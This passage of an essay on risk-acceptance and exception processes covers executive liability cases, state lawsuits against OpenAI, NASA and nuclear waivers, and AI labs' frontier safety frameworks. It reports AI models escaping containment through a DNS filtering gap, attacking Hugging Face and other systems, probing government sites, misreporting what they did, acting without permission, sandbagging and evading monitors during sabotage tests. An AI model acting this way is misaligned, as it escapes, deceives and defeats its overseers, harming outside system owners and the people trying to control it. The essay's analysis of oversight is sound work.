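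A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. His lawyers had argued that others at Uber, including one of its lawyers, knew how the company was handling the breach.

The jury did not convict Sullivan of accepting a risk or failing to prevent a theft, though security staff sometimes cite his case as a reason to avoid signing anything. The incriminating paperwork was false, and a truthful record of who approved the payment could have helped settle the argument about what his colleagues knew.

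The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, shows that an executive can be held personally responsible without signing a risk acceptance. A 2020 breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known of security problems since a 2018 incident in which an employee posted login details for the company's cloud account online. It also faulted Rellas for not hiring a senior executive to oversee security.

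The order, which the FTC finalised in January 2023, also applies to Rellas's later jobs. For ten years, he must ensure that any business that collects data on more than 25,000 people has a security programme if he leads it, owns a majority of it or is a senior officer responsible for its security. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him. She argued that chief executives have to prioritise among many risks and that the FTC was substituting its judgement for theirs. Drizly and Rellas settled, so no court ruled on the point.

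Rellas's case suggests that leaving security to others may not protect an executive. If nobody records who owns a risk, a regulator can treat the risk as the chief executive's.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, four months after agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no executive. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. No court has ruled on these allegations.

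If OpenAI did depart from its policies, exception records would show who permitted each departure and on what terms, which might help or badly damage its defence. The state also complains that OpenAI has so far handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A company that has no decision records, or withholds them, can be accused of hiding something as well as being careless.

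The complaint also concerns the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it published. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations.

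OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports about the Hugging Face hack, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

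In June, by contrast, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms to ChatGPT's users, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state accuses them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. These are also allegations, but an executive at an AI company can hardly assume that a state will sue only the company.

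### Should lawyers advise against writing it down?

Lawyers have good reason to worry that a written acceptance could become evidence that the company knew about a danger and went ahead. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned when the fuel tank of their General Motors car exploded. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which a company engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost General Motors $2.40 per car. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion. The law professor Kip Viscusi tested mock jurors' reactions to such calculations in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). The mock jurors gave carmakers no credit for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, and tended to punish them more for it.

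Hale's record has the same weakness. It multiplies the probable number of stolen mailboxes by $20,000, and a hostile lawyer would say that the company put a price on its customers' private mail. The record would be easier to defend, and the decision would probably be better, if the record also described the harm to customers and explained why the company thought a trial with 500 informed volunteers was fair to them.

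Other evidence remains even if nobody fills out the form. The SEC built much of its complaint against SolarWinds from emails, presentations and instant messages, including one in which an employee wrote "Well I just lied" during a call with a customer. People joke and exaggerate in chat, and they rarely list the safeguards. If thieves steal mail through the email assistant and the register has no entry, a jury may see an engineer's message calling the launch insane but nothing about the blocked recipients, the hourly tests or the off-switch.

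Avoiding or deleting records can count against a company. In 2023 the judge in *Epic Games v. Google* found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after a day unless someone chose to keep them. He told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

Routing everything through the legal department, another common suggestion, offers less protection than many managers think. US courts generally protect confidential requests for legal advice. But in 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a major breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. An exception form is a similar kind of business record. Hale can ask a lawyer separately whether the launch is legal, and that advice doesn't have to go in the register.

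The objection is strongest for companies that record warnings and then do nothing. A form that lists a serious danger, with no working compensating control and no end date, may well be worse in court than no form at all. But if a lawyer thinks an honest description of a launch would appal a jury, the company should take that as a reason to change the launch, because omitting the description leaves customers exposed to the same danger.

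The staff who objected probably lose the most when there is no record. The head of product may remember that security raised a few questions and was satisfied, while the security engineer remembers saying no. The engineer has less power and is the more obvious person to blame for a breach. A written objection doesn't guarantee fair treatment, as McDonald and Boisjoly found out, but it gives the engineer something to show an investigator. The company should therefore send each objector a copy of the final register entry, so they can correct it if someone has softened their words.

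## Which exceptions should be refused?

A company should refuse an exception if the people it could harm never agreed to the risk, the harm can't be undone, and the company couldn't pay for it. Ruth Hale's signature on an exception makes her answerable to her employer but doesn't help a stranger whose files have been stolen.

### Consent, repair and payment

People usually have at least one of three protections against risks that others take. They can refuse the risk beforehand, have the damage repaired afterwards, or be paid for it. One of these is often enough. Astronauts may die, which nobody can reverse or compensate them for, but they know the danger and choose to fly. A company that mistakenly locks strangers out of their accounts can restore their access. A driver may permanently injure a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, so the law requires drivers to carry insurance. If a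 company's launch puts strangers at risk without any of these protections, the company keeps the gain and the strangers bear the loss.

These tests should cover only harm that the missing control would have made less likely or less severe, and that security staff can describe step by step. If they covered every disaster someone could imagine, they would rule out almost every exception. A request that fails all three tests should be refused even if the estimated probability of harm is low, because nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of attack very well.

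The email assistant's restricted launch passes, though not easily. The 500 volunteers can agree to the risk if the company explains it, but the people who write to them can't. The company also can't recover a private email once someone has stolen it. The case therefore depends on whether the company could pay for the harm. Suppose it has $15 million in insurance and reserves, and the security team raises the earlier estimate of $20,000 a mailbox to $25,000 to cover harm to correspondents. The theft of all 500 mailboxes would then cost $12.5 million, which the company could just afford.

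A launch to all 10,000 customers could cost $250 million by the same calculation. Under the risk matrix, that request would go to the chief executive, who should not be able to approve it either, because the company couldn't cover a loss of that size. The smaller launch is acceptable because the server limits the number of accounts, so engineers must not be able to raise that limit without a new decision.

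Money can't fairly compensate people for some harms. For example, a violent former partner might learn from a stolen letter where someone now lives. The company can reduce this risk by excluding volunteers who work for shelters, clinics or law firms, but it can't eliminate it, and a reasonable head of privacy might still refuse to sign the exception.

### Running a dangerous model without a monitor

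Suppose a research team at an AI company wants to run a model that can break into outside systems. The team would give the model tools and leave it unmonitored for a week, because monitoring takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

The people at risk are the owners of other computer systems, and nobody has asked for their consent. OpenAI says its models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure in the July attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the victims included four other services.

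An owner can rebuild a damaged server but can't recall a copied file. The possible loss also has no obvious limit, whereas the email company can count 500 mailboxes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, Astra, that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rates this ability as "Critical" and warns that such a model could cause harm even if no user intends any. A company that can't say which systems the model might reach can't show that it could pay for the damage.

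The incidents so far don't prove that the damage would be enormous. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agencies said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information or had no effect on their systems. But somebody noticed these incidents, and the research team is asking for permission not to look for others like them.

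The team might offer network isolation as a compensating control. On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It then contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Without the monitor, staff might not have known about the escape.

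Hale can accept the email risk because the server limits it and staff can see when something goes wrong. The research team's request would take away that visibility, and nobody can say how large the risk could be. An executive could approve a different request, such as running the model with no tools on a machine with no network connection, which would remove the known routes to outsiders that the current request leaves open.

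### Putting a decision out of the executive's reach

An executive who has promised a launch will find it hard to refuse such requests, so a company can take some decisions away from that person in advance.

The simplest approach is to make some controls non-waivable, with no exception form for them. At an AI company, the list might include monitoring of any model that has tools and can attack outside systems, a log that the model can't alter, and a tested way to stop it. If one of these controls breaks, the work stops until engineers repair it. The list should be short, because staff will find ways around a long one. For any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone may waive this rule.

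Companies can also get around a fixed rule by rewriting it. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused some work in August, but it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its own policy in February. There can be good reasons to revise a rule written before such models existed. To keep a revision from working as a hidden exception, a company could require board approval for changes to the list and apply those changes only to projects that start afterwards.

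A *second key* is a required second approval from someone outside the product line, who can stop a launch but can't order one. At the email company, this would be stronger than the head of privacy's signature, because the chief executive can overrule the head of privacy's refusal, while only the board could overrule the holder of a second key. The board should also appoint the holder and set their pay. Engineers can prevent the server from starting until both approvals have been given. The holder needs to see the test results and security's objection in full, because these protections don't help if they see only a summary written by the product team.

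Board review suits the few decisions that could ruin the company. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, so managers have some reason to take their questions seriously. But directors meet rarely, depend on managers for information and may know little about computer security. They also owe their duties mainly to the company. They can properly risk shareholders' money, but they have no more right than Hale to accept a risk on behalf of people outside the company.

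A regulator has some claim to decide on people's behalf, because it acts under a law that their elected representatives made. It can also apply one standard to competing companies, which a company's internal veto cannot do.

### NASA's independent technical authority

When Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was responsible for its own costs and schedule and also granted waivers of its own safety requirements. Thousands of those waivers were open at the time. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

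NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers called technical warrant holders to make decisions in their own specialities. NASA soon changed this arrangement. Michael Griffin became administrator in April 2005, and by 2006 the agency had moved most of this authority to the engineering organisations at its field centres. The engineers there were closer to the work, but also to the programmes they had to judge.

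The arrangement was tested in June 2006, at the readiness review for the second shuttle flight after the accident. Foam had come off the fuel tank again on the first flight, and NASA had fixed only part of the problem. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign some foam-covered brackets first. Griffin overruled them, arguing that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's retirement and create schedule pressure later. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

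One safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, but his decision was far better than the one before Challenger, when the most senior officials never heard about the engineers' objections. Griffin heard the objections directly from the dissenters, and their names stayed on the record. The astronauts had also agreed to fly, and the shelter gave them a way to survive the failure everyone feared. The main remaining danger was to the shuttle and NASA's plans, which an administrator could reasonably put at risk.

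NASA's current rules for its programmes keep a version of the technical authority, with separate lines for engineering, safety and health, all funded independently of the programmes. The programme manager accepts a residual risk, but the technical authority must concur. If people could be hurt, those who would take the risk, or their representative, must formally consent. Disputes can go up to the administrator, the head of the agency, who can overrule everyone. The technical authority therefore lacks the sole power over waivers that the investigators wanted it to have, but a programme manager still can't approve a dangerous waiver alone.

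### How a nuclear plant gets an exemption

The owner of a US nuclear power plant must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for any exemption from federal safety rules. Under section 50.12 of the commission's regulations, an exemption must be lawful and consistent with national security, and it must not present "an undue risk to the public health and safety". There must also be a special circumstance, such as a rule that wouldn't serve its purpose at that plant, or compliance that would cost far more than the commission expected when it wrote the rule.

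Hardship can get an application considered, but it can't make up for an undue risk. Many companies don't judge the two separately, so a team with an urgent enough deadline can win approval for a risk that nobody would otherwise tolerate.

Exemptions can be quick. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nuclear plant owners feared they would have too few healthy workers to run the reactors, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission offered exemptions from its limits on working hours. For up to 60 days, a plant could raise the weekly maximum from 72 hours to 86 if it followed substitute limits to control fatigue.

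A separate emergency rule lets plant staff depart from their licence conditions when they must act immediately to protect the public and have no adequate permitted alternative. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its non-waivable controls, letting staff set one aside only to prevent greater harm to people and not to meet a launch date.

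Regulators make mistakes too, and moving a decision outside the company doesn't remove commercial pressure from it. In 2001 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted certain reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made the decision in large part to limit the owner's financial losses. The case involved a delayed inspection rather than a formal exemption.

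### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and after tests of Astra. Most of these pauses were partial.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research computers, if they could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack in July | Case by case, under new controls |
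| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen and test its research systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| Work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | As each piece of work met the rules; much was still paused on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather more evidence about safeguards and the model's behaviour | 28 August |
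| Some smaller experimental training | Not stated separately | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence about Astra, before it had proved that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, cites internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments as the basis for acting. By 1 September the company had more evidence, including attacks that Astra had built against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it confirmed the rating.

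OpenAI did not say in its August announcements who made these decisions, whether anyone asked to continue a paused run, or whether it granted any exceptions. Its internal safety advisory group can only make recommendations. When OpenAI described its new safeguards on 18 August, it had not yet published its full report on the attack, and Forlini thought it was hard to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The safeguards did not prevent the escape on 20 September, after which OpenAI paused training again.

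On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model could finish difficult tasks without help more often than its predecessors, but Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

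The decision was expensive. It came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. OpenAI was also preparing to go public and had fallen behind Anthropic in annualised revenue, with roughly $40 billion to Anthropic's more than $65 billion, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (August 2026). The cancellation is therefore fairly good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a valuable product at OpenAI.

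It's less clear how the decision was made. Jain explained it publicly but may not have made it herself, and news reports generally attribute it to the company. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's test scores, the score it needed to pass, or any account of disagreement among executives, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard that nobody could waive or whether senior managers weighed the results and could have decided otherwise.

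Jackson praised the decision but argued that no private company should be making it. The record of GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI did release, provides some evidence for this. Before the release, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. It had tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI cancelled the later version, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The results don't directly conflict, because the two tests measured different behaviour and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. But they suggest that a second approver should look at more than the company's own tests.

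### What a veto costs

A person who can stop a launch but never has to deliver one will probably stop too many. A second person whose approval is required has the same reason to refuse as security staff, and hardly anyone will ask who turned down a useful product.

A company can limit the damage by using the second key only for requests that come close to failing all three tests. The holder should have to explain in writing who could be harmed and how, what evidence would change the decision, and whether a narrower version of the request would pass. If the holder misses the deadline, the request should go to the board without counting as approved. The board should review refusals as well as approvals, including what was lost because refused work never happened.

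Those costs can fall on safety itself. Some of OpenAI's work with Astra already met its new security requirements, but much of it stayed paused until engineers could move it to safer systems. The paused work included safety and alignment research, which the company prioritised. OpenAI also acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate efforts by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Attackers with other tools don't have to wait. OpenAI gave full access first to a small group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Like the email assistant's restricted launch, this gives defenders some of the benefit without opening the tools to everyone.

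Competition is another reason to hesitate. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. In August the company said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its existing measures held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The argument has force if the companies that continue are less careful, but each company can say this about the others, and none is a neutral judge. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds all of them more than it supports exceptions that each company grants itself.

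It also has little bearing on the research team that wants to switch off its monitor, because the team can keep working with the monitor on if it pays for the extra computing. A safety purpose wouldn't change the answer either, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation meant to measure how dangerous the models were.

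## What do AI companies' own rules and the law say about overrides?

Most large AI companies let senior executives release a model against the advice of safety staff. Their published rules usually call for a written case for the release, but they rarely set an end date for accepting the risk or require anyone to disclose that staff objected. The law is not much stricter. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a record of the decision. California and New York mostly hold companies to whatever rules they publish, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

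All of these rules are about catastrophes. OpenAI's main policy covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The email company could lose all 500 volunteers' mail, at a cost of $12.5 million, and still be far below both thresholds. Exceptions that risk losses of that size fall under a company's internal security procedures.

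### OpenAI's chief executive has the last word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of ability in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

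Suppose OpenAI has built a model with High cyber ability, and its safeguards do badly in tests. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The second report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. In this case it recommends waiting a month.

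OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". That person can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says this is to prevent the group from being able to "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review. A limit on delay is reasonable, but this one is much broader than the problem, because leadership doesn't have to give the group a deadline first or show that it missed one.

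The framework sets no minimum rank for the designated person, who could be the executive whose product is waiting for release. US federal agencies are stricter and don't let an authorizing official's representative sign the risk acceptance.

The group is also not very independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. A member who often objects may not be reappointed. The framework also calls for recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is good advice for any security team, but it may discourage the group from proposing a delay.

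OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. But the framework does not require the chief executive to tell the committee when he or she rejects the group's advice, so a reversal may depend on a director asking whether that has happened. A reversal may also come too late, because the board could switch off a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers but couldn't undo an attack already carried out with it.

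### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The framework does not require the chief executive to record the reasons for rejecting the group's advice, so a complete file could contain a careful case for waiting but no explanation of why the company launched anyway.

For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. Even if its advisers disagreed with the decision, it could keep that promise without saying so.

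Employees can learn more than the public. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. If the group recommended waiting another month and the model launched the next day, an employee who had read the recommendation would know it had been rejected. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, and OpenAI says it will track and investigate those reports. But rejecting the recommendation isn't a breach, because the framework allows it.

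When OpenAI accepts a risk, the acceptance has no expiry date. OpenAI has to assess a model again if it changes the release conditions so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model or by publishing its weights. It also reviews its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. If nobody notices such an event, the acceptance continues indefinitely.

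The framework has an emergency fast track, but only for responding to new dangers. If a risk develops quickly, the group can process a report urgently while its chair arranges an immediate response with leadership. Overrides don't need a fast track because leadership can already override the group at any time.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

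This is the only departure that the framework requires OpenAI to announce as such. The rationale is that a safeguard prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at some kind of misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra protection would prevent little harm.

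But OpenAI could go down to 61% and still meet the requirement to stay ahead of its rival. If every company had the same rule, none would fall below the least careful developer, but all could end up close to it. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, since a second weakly protected model gives attackers another option if the first improves. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition, at a time when it has an obvious commercial reason to match its rival.

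### Has OpenAI replaced the 2025 rules?

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced them by late November 2026. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date and released no new text. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations would help with the revision.

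OpenAI has since kept using the old framework. On 1 September it linked to the 2025 version when it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, came out on 17 November and still follows the framework's categories. The passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) apply the same High and Critical thresholds. The chief executive can therefore presumably still accept any residual risk.

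It is less clear who now does the work behind the assessments. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Dissolving the team would matter more than an ordinary reorganisation, because the advisory group depends on someone to run the tests and write the reports.

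Astra also shows how hard it can be to tell an override from compliance. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still using the 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical, and it released the model two days later.

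OpenAI had paused much of its work with Astra in August. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections at release, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of entire sessions, and an alignment test that blocks internal use until the model passes. These protections may well have been enough, but outsiders can't use the 2025 framework to check because it gives detailed examples only for the High standard.

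The same overview gives an example of a risk that OpenAI knowingly accepted. In tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. The company said most of this evidence came from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

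That is a clear public explanation, and franker than most companies would give, but the overview does not say who accepted the risk, what the advisory group recommended, or what finding would lead OpenAI to reconsider the decision. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to fix the problem. If OpenAI had stated a limit when it accepted the risk in September, outsiders could now see whether the new model had exceeded it.

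### A written justification, with conditions

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The new document supplements the 2025 framework, which "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

Its main addition is that OpenAI must justify in writing each risk it accepts from a model, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. At the email company, the equivalent would be a note that the risk is acceptable only while the block on mail to strangers passes its hourly test.

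For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also updates its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". More training, connecting the model to new systems, or a serious incident could have this effect. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

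This is weaker than an expiry date, because missing a review does not force the company to withdraw the model. It still improves on the 2025 framework, because a justification that states its own conditions gives a later reviewer something specific to check.

The document also appears to forbid overrides. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough protection. But for the details of how to decide what is acceptable, the document refers readers back to the 2025 framework, which gives the chief executive the final say. An executive who wants to launch can therefore do so without breaking the rule, as long as they conclude that the risk is acceptable and write down why.

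The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the document go to that board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's rule for proceeding in a dangerous market

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as voluntary in February, when it rewrote the text and dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that more flexible responses replaced that commitment, and that one board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

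Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports that give its reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that these reports assess both overall risk and *marginal risk*, which is the danger one company's model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. A model could add very little danger even if the total from all such models is unacceptably high.

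Anthropic can therefore report that the industry as a whole is creating too much risk, and go ahead anyway. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if it rests partly on the argument about marginal risk. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors.

Of the companies' published rules, this is probably the closest to a proper exception process for catastrophic risk. Anthropic gives its reasons in public, and people above the chief executive have to agree when managers could easily abuse the argument for an exception. Requiring approval from a body with no shares in the company also partly addresses the problem of executives accepting risks on behalf of strangers.

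The weakness is that the extra approval depends on which argument the managers use. If they claim that the company's own safeguards make the model safe enough, they don't need the marginal-risk argument or the extra approval, even if the safeguards are doubtful. A rule based on the remaining risk, or on an objection from security, would be harder to avoid. But a company can also misjudge the remaining risk, whereas anyone can see whether an argument mentions competitors.

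### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four companies' published frameworks are generally less detailed about disagreements. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months), so some of the 2025 texts described here may have changed.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its name with OpenAI's document, is the most explicit about trade-offs. Staff must argue in writing that they have reduced the model's risk to a low or medium level and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to approve the release. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but as at OpenAI, the promise depends on who decides what is sufficient.

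The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, gives the decision to corporate governance bodies instead of a named executive. It calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A governance body can bring more knowledge to the decision than one person can, but its members can blame each other if the decision turns out badly, which is why a working exception process names a single risk owner.

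Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and can ask for more information, require more protection or approve the release. Meta says it will stop developing a model with Critical risk that it can't reduce, and will not release one with High risk. The framework does not provide for a leader to waive these outcomes. An override could therefore happen when Meta judges which risk level a model belongs to.

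xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets numerical limits for release. For example, a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, it must lie less than half of the time. Numbers like these make an override easy to recognise, because a model that answers 3 questions in 20 has plainly failed. They don't guarantee that the limit is a sensible one, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. xAI also plans to assign risk owners, though the framework does not appear to say who could release a model that missed a limit.

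| Company and version | Who decides | Is the reason written? | Does the acceptance expire? | Who is told | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | The chief executive or a designee | Yes, with conditions under which it may lapse; no stated duty to explain rejected advice | No date; six-monthly check on some reports | The public, with redactions; the board can ask; employees can request a summary | The board |
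| Anthropic, 2026 | Management; the board and the Trust must also approve some marginal-risk decisions | Yes, in risk reports | No fixed date known; new reports appear regularly | The public, with redactions | The board, under its ordinary powers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Corporate governance bodies | Yes, in a safety case | No date | Governments, if the company finds a serious unmitigated risk to public safety and thinks sharing would help | Not stated |
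| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Yes, in the recommendation | No date | The executive officers; no specific public notice of an override | Not stated, though the board has oversight |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | Staff assess the remaining risk; no stated duty to explain an override | No date | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No date | Not stated | Not stated |

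"Not stated" means only that the public document is silent, since the company may have an internal rule.

### The European code: proceed only if the risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with accepting risk, and Meta declined to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

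A signatory must define in advance which risks it considers acceptable, and include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protection, restrict or withhold the model, or assess the risks again.

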